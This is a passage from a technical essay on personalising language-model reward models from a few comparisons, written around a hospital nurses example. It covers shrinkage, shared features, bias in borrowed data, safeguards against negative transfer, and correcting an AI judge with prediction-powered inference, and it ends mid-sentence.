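On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried. The serious failures were on HelpSteer2, a dataset without annotator identities, where Raj treated the five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. When Raj trained reward models only on coherence, PEBS reduced the error on that criterion by 42% with Phi-3-medium and 20% with Mistral-Small. With Yi-1.5-34B and Llama-3-8B, it raised the error to 2.1 and 2.7 times that of the common line.

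The two models that failed gave almost the same score to every answer. A slope fitted to nearly constant rewards is very noisy, but in theory V would then be large and the slope would get almost no weight. Raj does not claim to know the cause of the failures. These results are weak evidence about how PEBS treats raters because they come from five criteria rather than five people. Still, a developer should check that a reward model's scores vary before fitting lines to them.

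In the test that held out whole conversations, Raj also compared PEBS with a method labelled P-GenRM, which groups raters into clusters and fits one line to each cluster. P-GenRM reduced the error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. This suggests that borrowing from similar raters can work better than shrinking everyone towards one average. Demographic groups would not be a good substitute for these clusters, because only gender, out of the six characteristics Raj examined, had a reliable relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

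The original P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a very different system, a language model trained to write a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it judges the answers. The paper reports pair accuracy, which PEBS cannot change. On a version of PRISM filtered for personal preferences, P-GenRM was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Averaging 16 sets of criteria for the user with eight from similar users raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 68.1%, but using 32 sets for the user alone raised it to 67.7%. That difference is too small to show that similar users helped.

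### Relabelling and retraining

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained language models on the new labels with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. This can change rankings because the new model learns its own preferences from the relabelled data. On people not in the training data, pair accuracy rose 8.8 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run and an average of 12.9 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

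These large gains are hard to credit to shrinkage. When the same person rated both answers in a pair, the corrected rewards pick the same winner as the original rewards. Relabelling can replace a rater's inconsistent choices with the reward model's more consistent ones, but the original rewards would have produced the same labels. The correction could make a difference only if some pairs combined answers rated by different people, or if training used the size of the reward gap as well as which answer scored higher. A fair test of PEBS would compare these models with ones trained on pairs relabelled by the original rewards.

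## Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

PEBS never changes the order of one rater's answers, because it only rescales a single reward. The order can change if the reward is a sum of several parts and each person has their own weight on each part. The usual form is

reward for a person = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The shared features, φ, are numbers that describe an answer, such as how long or how formal it is. The personal weights, w, express how much one person likes or dislikes each feature. A model learns the features from borrowed data, which consists of many people's comparisons, so the person's few direct comparisons have to determine only the weights.

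### A penalty in place of k

Even a short list of weights can be too much to learn from a handful of comparisons. Suppose people's weights on each feature are normally distributed around a population weight μ with variance τ². The most probable weights for one person are then the ones that minimise

Bradley–Terry loss summed over the person's comparisons + |w − μ|² / (2τ²)

The second term is a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared distance between the person's weights and the population's. (Ridge penalties are more often centred on zero. Here that would pull a new person towards having no preferences at all.)

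If two answers differ by one unit in a single feature, and the person prefers one of them with probability p, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimated weight, meaning the reciprocal of its variance. The prior contributes a precision of 1/τ². The share of the estimate that rests on direct feedback is therefore roughly

Z = np(1 − p) / [np(1 − p) + 1/τ²] = n / (n + k), where k = 1 / [p(1 − p)τ²]

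If τ, the spread between groups on the reward scale, is 0.42 and p is 0.60, k is about 24, as before. Individuals probably differ more than group averages do, which would make τ larger. If τ is 1, with the same p, k is about 4.

### One nurse and two features

Suppose the two features are whether an answer is the longer one and whether it states a next step, with population weights of 0.41 and 0.20. A longer answer without a next step then scores 0.21 higher than a shorter answer with one, so the model predicts that people choose the longer answer 55% of the time.

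One nurse makes eight comparisons. In four of them only the length differs, and she picks the longer answer once. In the other four only the next step differs, and she picks the answer that has one every time. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives, for each feature,

weight = population weight + τ² × (times she chose the feature − times the fitted weight predicts)

With τ at 1, the length weight must satisfy w = 0.41 + 1 − 4σ(w). The solution is −0.30. At that weight, the model predicts 1.71 choices of the longer answer in four, and 0.41 + 1 − 1.71 = −0.30. For the next step, the solution is 1.16, where the model predicts 3.04 choices in four, and 0.20 + 4 − 3.04 = 1.16.

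| Feature | Population weight | Chosen | Weight from her choices alone | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.41 | 1 of 4 | −1.10 | −0.30 |
| States a next step | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.16 |

Her combined length weight lies 47% of the way from the population's weight to her own, close to the 50% that the formula for Z gives when n and k are both 4. Without the penalty, four unanimous choices would give the next step an infinite weight, because a larger weight always fits those choices better.

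The shorter answer with a next step now scores 1.46 higher than the longer one, and the model predicts that she will choose it 81% of the time. The ranking reversed only because the prior was wide enough. If τ were 0.2, her weights would be 0.36 and 0.27, and the longer answer would still rank first.

The pairs she sees also matter. If all eight comparisons had been between a longer answer without a next step and a shorter answer with one, her choices would reveal only the difference between the two weights. The estimate of their sum would stay at the population's 0.61 whatever she chose.

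### Learning the features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested shared features without a penalty for departing from the population in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They replaced the single score at the output of a small language model with 32 features and gave each rater separate weights on those features during training. For a new person, they kept the features fixed and changed only the weights.

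Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or share of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score on those preferences. The training set contained 60,829 examples with choices from 60 raters, and the test used 500 new simulated raters. The reward model had to learn useful features from the choices, without seeing the 13 properties. A single reward model shared by all raters, with no personal weights, correctly predicted 62.6% of the new raters' choices.

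| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with personal weights | Difference from the common model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 |

With five comparisons or fewer, a new person would be better off with the common model. Barreto and colleagues regard this as intrinsic to the problem, since many combinations of tastes can explain a few choices. But an estimate shrunk towards the population's weights should start near the common model's accuracy and improve with more comparisons.

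Real people would probably need more comparisons than these simulated ones, who never contradict themselves. In the retest described earlier, people changed their answer about a third of the time. A somewhat more realistic test used published reward models in place of people. With 50 comparisons, personal weights matched or beat the common model in most cases. But the test kept only examples on which at least three of the eight or ten stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which makes personal weights look more useful than they would be on ordinary data.

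The features seem to depend on knowing who gave each label. When Barreto and colleagues kept the common model's features and refitted only its last layer to ten comparisons, accuracy was 62.9%, barely higher than before refitting. They conclude that a model trained without rater identities does not capture what people disagree about. They may be right, but ten comparisons may also have been too few to fit that layer, which had 1,024 weights instead of 32.

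They also prove a limit on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new people. The limit depends on σ²/n + τ², where σ² and τ² are here the variances of the loss within and between raters, so for a fixed budget it is tightest with one comparison from each of many raters. This limit concerns how well results carry over to new people, but the model still needs several comparisons from each rater to learn which raters share a taste.

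### A prior fixed in advance

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a method that uses a prior. It starts with existing reward functions, such as 16 measures of a story's quality, and a set of language models, each trained to score well on one of those functions. The method estimates a person's weights on the reward functions from pairwise comparisons, then uses those weights to average the models' parameters into a personal language model.

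The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Their prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which treats all the rewards alike, so its mean gives each of the 16 story rewards a weight of 1/16. Shen and colleagues set its spread from the correlations between rewards, before collecting any preferences. Empirical Bayes would instead estimate the mean and spread from other people's comparisons. The method therefore shrinks each person's estimated weights towards equal weights, which would match the population's average only by chance.

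Shen and colleagues report win rates rather than accuracy. A win means that a simulated person preferred the personal model's output to that of an equal average of the language models. For summaries of radiology reports, their figures imply that the win rate rose from 75.1% after 10 comparisons to 83.3% after 25, 90.6% after 50 and 91.7% after 100, then fell to 88.4% after 500. Between 100 and 500 comparisons, it rose from 64.3% to 76.1% for stories and from 77.1% to 78.7% for image captions. These rates exclude ties and cases where the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. After 500 comparisons, order changed the verdict on 34.9% of the summaries. Counting all the excluded cases as half a win lowers the win rate for those summaries from 88.4% to 74.0%.

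The prior made the weights more stable but often made the outputs worse. Between different samples of 100 comparisons, the summary weights moved by a total of 0.47 on average with the prior and 0.81 without it. But against outputs from the version without a prior, outputs from the version with one won only 28.4% of decided comparisons on summaries, 44.7% on captions and 43.4% on stories. One possible explanation is that the prior pulls towards equal weights, which are a poor fit for people with strong and specific tastes, so the added bias outweighed the reduction in variance. Another is that averaging models works best with weights more extreme than the person's true ones, in which case the result is weak evidence about the prior.

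In simulations, the intervals for the weights after 10 or 25 comparisons were no narrower than those from the prior alone. This makes sense because 29 weights that add up to 1 can vary in 28 independent directions, and Shen and colleagues prove that ten comparisons give direct information about at most ten of them. The summaries had already improved by then, so a personal model can be useful long before the weights are well known.

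### Carrying the uncertainty into the reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a normal distribution in a space of possible tastes. The mean is the best guess about the person, and the variance is how uncertain that guess is. A neural network turns each of the person's comparisons into such a distribution, and the method combines these distributions, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The person's weight on each of 8 or 12 preference styles then depends on how close the combined distribution is to that style. The method learns the styles, which together form its prior, from everyone's comparisons.

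Each style has its own reward for an answer. For two answers, let M be the average of the styles' reward differences, weighted by the person's weights, and V the variance of those differences with the same weights. The predicted probability is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(M / √(1 + πV/8))

Suppose one style favours answer A by 2 and another favours B by 1. For someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, M is 1.7 and V is 0.81, so the probability of choosing A is 0.81 instead of the 0.85 that M alone would give. With equal weights, M is 0.5 and V is 2.25, so the probability is 0.59 instead of 0.62. Because the denominator is always positive, V can make a prediction less confident but cannot reverse it. V measures only how far the person's weights spread over styles that disagree, so someone with truly mixed tastes would have a high V even after a thousand comparisons.

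Lee and colleagues tested the method on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated person's taste is a mixture of ten reward models. For new people with very diverse tastes and nine comparisons each, the method was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single model shared by everyone. Two methods that estimate each person's weights separately reached 88.6% and 81.1%. With this little data, they did worse than no personalisation, as Reward Features did with fewer than ten comparisons. Replacing the learned prior with a standard normal one lowered the new method's accuracy to 91.4%. Removing some other components lowered it nearly as much, so the improvement doesn't come from the learned prior alone.

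The gains were smaller with real people. On PRISM, with about ten comparisons per new person, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the common model. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from one to nine, their method was the most accurate at every number. Its advantage over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, with a single comparison. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons per new person, it scored 62.4% against 60.4%.

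Some of these gains may reflect the common model's different design rather than personal preferences. In the stricter test, Eldagla and colleagues removed only the personal part of one model and detected no difference. Lee and colleagues' results on confidence are more convincing. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027.

### Preferences that the features leave out

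Two answers with identical features get the same reward whatever the weights, so no weighting of the shared features can capture a preference for something they don't measure. Suppose a nurse wants doses in the units her ward's pumps display, but no feature registers units. She could choose the right units in all forty comparisons, and the model would still not learn to recognise them. If answers with the right units also tend to be longer, the fit will raise her weight on length. The model will then score long answers highly even when their units are wrong, and more comparisons will not remove this bias.

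One of Shen and colleagues' simulated readers prefers stories in which wrongdoers make amends over stories that end in punishment. None of the 16 story rewards measures this, so the weights can at best capture something correlated with it, such as empathy. Adding features would cover more tastes only if people in the borrowed data disagree about them, and each new feature adds a weight to estimate. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 8 or 12 styles and then declined slightly.

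Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, also suspect that combinations of shared rewards are too restrictive. Their alternative, P-TTT, uses test-time training, which means updating some of a model's internal parameters while it is in use. For each of the person's comparisons, it changes a matrix of parameters by

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is a fixed step size. A new answer then gains reward if its representation resembles those of the chosen answers more than those of the rejected ones.

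Wang and colleagues gave each method four comparisons per simulated person. The closest competitor, MRM, also adapts to each person, but only by reweighting shared reward functions.

| Simulated people | Common model | MRM | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Four types | 58.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Mixtures of ten reward models | 48.8% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

With a second language model, P-TTT led MRM by 2.3 to 5.1 points. The mixtures come from PersonalLLM, but the pairs seem much harder than those in Lee and colleagues' test, since the common model scored 48.8% here and 90.5% there. P-TTT also responds to the direction of a person's choices. When Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, which reversed the correct prediction, P-TTT changed its prediction 78% of the time, compared with 14% for a model that read the same comparisons in its prompt.

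These results show that P-TTT makes better use of four comparisons, but they don't test the objection. The two types of people care about helpfulness or honesty, the four types add instruction following and truthfulness, and all of these types appear in training. The new people in the third test are new mixtures of the same ten reward models. A direct test would leave one preference out of training and check whether P-TTT could learn it from a new person.

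The mathematics suggests that P-TTT relaxes the restriction without removing it. In the single-layer version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the change in an answer's reward is proportional to

[sum of (k⁺ − k⁻) over the person's comparisons] · k(new answer)

This is again a set of personal weights multiplied by shared features, but the features are now the entries of the model's internal representation, typically thousands of them. Such a representation is more likely than a list of 32 features to encode the units of a dose. If it doesn't, P-TTT cannot learn the preference either.

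P-TTT also has no counterpart to k. Each comparison changes the parameters by a full step, even if the model already predicted the choice. These steps add up, so after 100 similar comparisons the personal adjustment would be 25 times as large as after four. In the nurse's example, each further choice moves the weights less as the model gets better at predicting it. A step size tuned for four comparisons may therefore be too large for someone who has made 100.

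## When all the borrowed data is wrong in the same direction

Credibility weights, PEBS and ridge penalties all pull the nurses' estimate towards a value learned from other people. If every borrowed source favours long answers more than the nurses do, all three methods pull the estimate towards overvaluing length, and the formula for k has no term for this shared bias.

### Heterogeneity and systematic bias

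Heterogeneity, τ², is the spread between sources. Systematic bias, b, is the gap that would remain between their average and the target even with an unlimited number of sources. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) separates the two in studying how companies could reuse old product experiments to estimate the effect of a new change. Each old experiment tested something slightly different, so its result misestimates the new effect by some amount. The average of these errors corresponds to b, and their spread corresponds to τ².

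Ignoring label noise, the average of m sources has a mean squared error of

b² + τ²/m

If b is 0.10 and τ² is 0.01, the error is 0.02 with one source, 0.011 with ten and 0.01001 with a thousand, because adding sources averages out the heterogeneity but not the bias.

A bias in the borrowed data has the same effect on the estimate whether it reflects a real difference in taste or a fault in the labels. Nurses may have different tastes because they have less time to read than the people who gave the borrowed labels, or those people may have picked the longer answer without reading either one.

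### Agreement between sources

The hospital can measure quite well how much its borrowed sources differ from each other, but it has only 40 labels for measuring how much they differ from the nurses. The credibility formula uses the first difference as a stand-in for the second. This is reasonable if the nurses are exchangeable with the sources, but badly wrong if the sources share an error.

Suppose the hospital borrows from a panel of AI judges, whose rates of choosing the longer answer have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of only 0.02. Then τ² is 0.0004, k is about 600, and the nurses' 40 comparisons get a weight of 0.06. Their estimate is 0.59. If their true rate is 0.40, the estimate will be too high by

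(1 − Z)b = 0.94 × 0.20 = 0.19

on average. The formula for the remaining variance puts the typical error at 0.019, a tenth of the real figure. The hospital would therefore be most confident in the case where it is most mistaken.

More labels from these judges, or from more judges of the same kind, would not change the error. Labels from the nurses would reduce it, but the nurses would need to make about 600 comparisons, or 70 hours of work, just to bring the estimate halfway from 0.60 to 0.40.

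Sources that disagree can actually be more useful. The most flexible method that Zhang and colleagues study gives each source its own weight, chosen so that the weighted sources match part of the direct data. With very many sources, its mean squared error approaches

[v/(τ² + v)]² b² + [τ²/(τ² + v)]² V

Here v is the noise in each source's average, and V is the noise in the direct data used for matching. Suppose 20 of the nurses' comparisons are used for matching, v and V are both 0.012, and b is 0.20. The error is 0.037 if τ² is 0.0004 and 0.014 if τ² is 0.01. The error is lower when τ² is larger because the sources are more spread out, so some are close to the nurses and the method can give those more weight. Even 0.014 is more than twice the error of just using all 40 of the nurses' labels.

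### The best weight for a known bias

If the hospital knew the size of the bias, it could choose the weight accordingly. With plenty of borrowed labels, the borrowed average has almost no noise, and its mean squared error is b². Putting b² in place of τ² in Bühlmann's derivation gives

Z = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

If the bias is 0.20, the right k is 0.23/0.04, or about 6, rather than the 600 inferred from the agreement between the AI judges. With that k, the nurses' labels get a weight of 0.87 and the estimate is 0.43. If the bias is 0.08, their weight is 0.53.

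With the best weight, the error is Z times that of the direct labels alone, so borrowing always helps at least a little. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite bias and any number of sources. Borrowing lowers the error by 13% if the bias is 0.20 and by 47% if it is 0.08. But the formula is best only for a hospital that knows the size of the bias without knowing its direction. A hospital that knew both would subtract the bias. It would be odd to know only the size, so the formula is more useful as a benchmark than as a method.

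### Detecting the bias

The obvious estimate of the bias is the gap between the two averages, here 0.20. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that its variance is the sum of the variances of the two averages. Estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the nurses' rate directly. If the hospital subtracts the whole estimated gap from the borrowed average, it gets 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which is the nurses' own average again. (This assumes that the two sets of labels are independent. If the nurses and an AI judge label the same pairs, the hospital can measure the gap more precisely.)

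With 40 comparisons, the variance of the nurses' average is 0.0058. A bias of 0.08 has a slightly larger square, 0.0064, so it makes the borrowed average no better than the nurses' own. The standard error of the gap is about 0.076, so a significance test at the usual 5% level would detect this bias only about 18% of the time.

The hospital would need about 280 comparisons to detect the bias 80% of the time. With that many, the nurses' average would have a variance of 0.0008, and the borrowed average's squared error would be nearly eight times as large. So when the hospital is estimating a single rate, it no longer has much use for the borrowed data once it has enough comparisons to reliably detect a harmful bias.

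Machine-learning researchers call the harm from unsuitable borrowed data "negative transfer". Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by running the same algorithm with and without the borrowed data and comparing its error on the target task. They stress that the result depends on how much direct data there is. With a bias of 0.08, the borrowed average is better than the nurses' own when they have made 20 comparisons, about equal at 36, and almost three times as bad at 100. The same borrowed set could therefore help one ward and harm another that has the same preferences but more labels.

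### What no method can do

For a single quantity with normally distributed noise, any method that beats the direct labels when the bias is small must do worse than them at some larger bias, even if it is designed to stop borrowing when the bias is large. Oberst and colleagues note that this follows from Stein's result for a single target. They call the largest bias at which a method still beats the direct labels its bias threshold.

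Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, study the best worst-case performance possible when combining a small randomised trial with a much larger observational study whose bias is at most some limit. If that limit is below the trial's standard error, the analyst should pool the two as though there were no bias, and otherwise ignore the observational study. No method can improve on this worst-case performance by more than a constant factor. For the nurses, the dividing line is a bias of 0.076.

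The analyst seldom knows the limit on the bias. Chen and colleagues show that a single estimate can do nearly as well without it, with a squared error larger by at most a logarithmic factor. But a confidence interval has to cover the true value whatever the bias is, so without a known limit it must stay about as wide as the one from the trial alone, even if the bias is zero. The nurses' own 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, and the 4,000 borrowed labels cannot narrow it much unless the hospital assumes a limit on their bias. These are large-sample results that leave out constant factors, which can matter a good deal with 40 labels.

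The position is better with several targets. Green and Strawderman (1991) adapted the James–Stein method to shrink a set of unbiased estimates towards a set of possibly biased ones. With K targets, the method multiplies every gap between a direct and a borrowed estimate by

1 − (K − 2)(σ²/n)/S, where S is the sum of the squared gaps

The expected total error is then lower than with the direct estimates alone, whatever the biases. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024), a review of such methods, lists two conditions, at least three targets and independent estimates. The 1991 version also assumes equal noise, according to *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023). A later method in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) needs at least four targets for its guarantee.

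Suppose the hospital wants to estimate ten tendencies, such as the nurses' preferences about length, tone and stating a next step, each from 40 comparisons. If the borrowed data is right about all ten, the method reduces the total error by 80%. If the data is off by 0.20 on all ten, the method reduces the total error by only about 8%. If the data is right about nine and off by 0.20 on length, the total error falls by about 45%, but the error on length more than doubles.

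A prior can also rule out the truth. *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the borrowed source has a rate of 0.8 and the target a rate of 0.6, but the analyst's prior allows them to differ by at most 0.1. The estimate settles at 0.7, the allowed value nearest the target's true rate, no matter how many target labels arrive.

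Wu and colleagues measure the damage by regret, the total log loss over a series of predictions minus the loss from predicting with the true rate. Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of labels if the prior gives every rate some probability, but in proportion to the number of labels if the prior excludes the true rate. In the example, regret under a uniform prior would be about 2.7 after 1,000 labels and 3.9 after 10,000, compared with at least 23 and 226 under the faulty prior.

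The beta prior behind the credibility weight doesn't exclude any rate between 0 and 1, so enough direct labels will always overcome it. A misplaced prior adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of a steadily growing one, but that amount can be large. If k is 600, the prior is centred on 0.60 and the nurses' true rate is 0.40, the added regret is about 46.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Statisticians have several ways to limit the harm. The table shows how each performs with the nurses' 40 comparisons. Each figure is the method's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error from using the nurses' labels alone, so a figure above 1 means the hospital would have done better not to borrow. The calculations assume normal noise with a standard error of 0.076 and no noise in the borrowed average.

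| Method | No bias | Bias of 0.08 | Bias of 0.20 | Bias of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed average only | 0 | 1.11 | 6.96 | 27.8 |
| Test at the 5% level, then pool | 0.28 | 1.34 | 2.27 | 1.01 |
| Move at most one standard error | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| Power prior worth 23 labels | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 4.11 |
| Mixture prior, half and half | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.84 | 1.04 |
| Weight based on the observed gap | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

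The hospital tests whether the nurses' rate differs from the borrowed average, and pools the data if the difference is not significant. The test protects well against very large biases but usually misses moderate ones. It starts to do worse than the direct labels alone at a bias of about 0.06, and at its worst, near 0.16, its error is about two and a half times as large as theirs. Even with no bias, the test rejects the borrowed data one time in 20, when the nurses' average is furthest from the truth.

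A single comparison can also change this method's estimate a lot. If the nurses had chosen the longer answer in 18 of 40 comparisons, the difference would not be significant and the estimate would be 0.60. If they had chosen it in 17, the difference would be significant and the estimate would be 0.43. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with very many sources, the method always has a higher error than the better of two simpler policies, always borrowing and never borrowing, though the hospital doesn't know which of those is better.

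**Limiting the movement.** Chen and colleagues propose a limit like Efron and Morris's, but their method moves the direct average all the way to the borrowed one unless the limit stops it. With a limit of one standard error, the nurses' estimate is 0.48. The method does very well when there is no bias, and a large bias can at most double the error. Unlike the test, it never discards the borrowed data, so it still moves the estimate by the full limit however large the gap is. In theory the limit should rise slowly with the sample size, in proportion to the square root of its logarithm. Using that square root directly as the limit gives about 1.9 standard errors for 40 labels. The nurses' estimate would then be 0.55, and the worst-case error would be 4.7 times that of the direct labels.

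A **power prior** counts each borrowed label as a fixed fraction of a direct one. At 0.00575, the 4,000 borrowed labels count as 23, which gives them the same weight as a k of 23. This is the best method in the table for a bias of 0.08, and it beats using the direct labels alone up to a bias of 0.16. But its error has no upper limit, because the weight stays the same however large the gap is. The fraction also has to shrink as the borrowed set grows. If the hospital kept it at 0.00575 and switched to a set the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, the borrowed data would count as 233 labels. When the borrowed data is unbiased, the discount leaves 40% of the original error, while pooling would remove nearly all of it.

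**Robust mixture priors** come from clinical trials that borrow data from earlier ones. The analyst assigns some probability to the borrowed data being relevant and the rest to a vague prior, then updates those probabilities using the direct data. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its nurses' true rate is 0.60, and otherwise considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Sixteen choices in 40 are about five times as probable under the second possibility, so the chance that the borrowed average applies falls to 17% and the estimate is 0.44. This method makes better use of good data than the power prior does, and it almost ignores data that is very far off. It is weakest at biases of around 0.20, which are large enough to make the estimate worse but too small to show clearly in 40 labels.

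The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. If the hospital had started with 90%, the estimate would be 0.53, and the reward model would predict that the nurses prefer longer answers. With so little direct data, choosing the starting probability is largely a matter of judgement.

**Using the observed gap as the bias.** Oberst and colleagues propose putting the observed gap into the formula for a known bias, which gives a weight of 0.87 for the nurses. Because the observed gap includes noise, the method borrows too little when there is no bias and keeps nearly half of the original error. But its error is never more than about 25% above that of the direct labels. It has less error than they do until the bias reaches about 0.11, a higher threshold than for the test, the limit or the mixture prior. In simulations, Oberst and colleagues also found that the method had a higher threshold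 than the recent alternatives they tried.

No row is best throughout. A hospital that has good reason to expect a small bias should probably use a fixed discount, and one that fears a large bias and cannot rule it out should use the observed gap.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) review about fifty approaches in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* and list only six that are guaranteed to avoid negative transfer, which they call secure transfer. One, for face detection, ensures that the adapted model is no worse than the borrowed one, which would help the nurses little if the borrowed model is itself wrong. Another assumes that some combination of the borrowed models gives the right answer for the target, but if all of them favour long answers, no weighted average of them will favour short ones.

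### Evidence that sources share their biases

Length is the best-documented case. Ferrara and colleagues' annotators and Elhassan and colleagues' clinicians are very different groups, but both preferred longer answers. For a hospital that borrowed data from both, this agreement is some evidence that its nurses like long answers too. But the groups would also agree if comparing answers on a screen encourages everyone to pick the longer one, including people who would rather have the shorter one at work.

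Reward models trained on human choices have a similar problem. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models on pairs from a public set of human votes, selected so that style conflicts with the answer people preferred. The models picked the preferred answer in 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures overstate how often the models are wrong in general, because the test leaves out pairs in which style and preference point the same way. But they show that the errors are in the same direction. A hospital that averaged the five scores, or took a majority vote, would keep most of the bias and get a misleadingly low estimate of heterogeneity.

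Liu and colleagues also offer a remedy that requires no retraining. Their method finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to an attribute such as length, confidence or flattery, and reduces its effect on the reward. Average accuracy rose from 33% to 51% on the style-conflict pairs and from 52.5% to 60.8% on another difficult benchmark. When they used one of the edited reward models to select answers or train a language model, the answers were less padded and less flattering, and an AI judge rated their quality as similar.

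The method selects its edits for a new dataset without using any preferences from it. This saves the work of collecting them, but the method can't distinguish an unwanted bias from a real preference. It would weaken the reward for length both for the nurses and for a group that wants long answers.

Language models also have cognitive biases, the systematic reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested two models on questions designed to provoke such errors, including anchoring on an initial figure and persisting because of sunk costs. Before any further training, one model gave the least biased answer only 42.4% of the time and the other only 45.8%.

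Language models recognise some kinds of bias much better than others. Horter and colleagues asked one to pick the more biased of two answers, and checked it on 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias. For some kinds, it was wrong so consistently that they reversed its verdicts. With that correction it was right 82.2% of the time. A few labels known to be correct revealed these consistent errors, which asking the model more often would not have done.

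Judges built on the same language model may also share self-preference, a bias toward that model's own writing. This would make them agree with one another for a reason unrelated to the nurses.

### Optimising against a biased reward model

Developers use a reward model to train another model, called the policy, which writes the answers. This step can turn a slight bias into a very large one. Training usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the policy's original behaviour. If the policy chooses between a long and a short answer, the best solution multiplies its original odds of choosing the long one by

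e^(d/c), where d is the reward bonus for length and c is the strength of the penalty

On the borrowed data, d is 0.41. Suppose c is 0.1 and the policy starts with even odds of writing the long or the short answer. The odds of the long answer become e^(0.41/0.1), or about 60 to 1, so the policy writes it 98% of the time. The nurses, who chose the long answer in 40% of their comparisons, would almost never see a short one.

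Small errors matter most when the estimated rate is near one half. The credibility estimate of 0.47 gives a bonus of −0.11, and the policy writes the long answer 25% of the time. The mixture prior that began at 90% gives an estimate of 0.53, which raises the share to 77%. A difference of 0.06 in the estimated rate changes the share of long answers by about 50 percentage points.

Horter and colleagues observed this effect in training. They simulated annotators who chose a biased answer over a correct one at fixed ratios, trained reward models on the labels, and then trained language models against those reward models. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the language model answered correctly 47.9% of the time. With three biased labels for every correct one, it answered correctly 1.8% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels were correct. The figure was the same at five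 to one.

They then used the AI judge to give less weight to labels that looked biased. With the same three-to-one labels, accuracy rose to 67.6%. This large improvement depends on the judge detecting the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds that it identified little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point.

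## Measuring the bias and subtracting it

The safeguards described so far limit how far the borrowed average can move the nurses' estimate, but they don't correct that average. If the borrowed labels come from an AI judge, the hospital can also run the judge on the pairs its nurses have compared, measure the average difference between the two sets of choices, and subtract it from the judge's average on other pairs.

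Measuring a bias is safer than assuming one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which removing a judge's assumed bias towards longer summaries lowered its success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43, because human raters also scored longer summaries higher.

### The prediction-powered estimate

For a given pair, let Y be a nurse's choice and f the judge's, with 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. The nurses' true rate equals the average of f over all pairs minus the average of f − Y. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the first average from the judge's many labels and the second from the few pairs that people have also labelled:

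estimate = (average of f over N pairs) − (average of f − Y over n pairs)

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both sets of pairs are random samples from the same population. The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

variance = σ²(f)/N + σ²(f − Y)/n

When N is large, the second term dominates. For yes-or-no labels, the square of f − Y is 1 when the judge and the nurse disagree and 0 otherwise, so σ²(f − Y) is ν − b², where ν is the rate of disagreement and b is the judge's bias. For a given rate of disagreement, a larger bias therefore makes the correction more precise, because one-sided errors are more predictable. But if ν − b² is larger than p(1 − p), the variance of a nurse's label, the hospital would do better to ignore the judge.

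Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem with a tuning parameter, λ:

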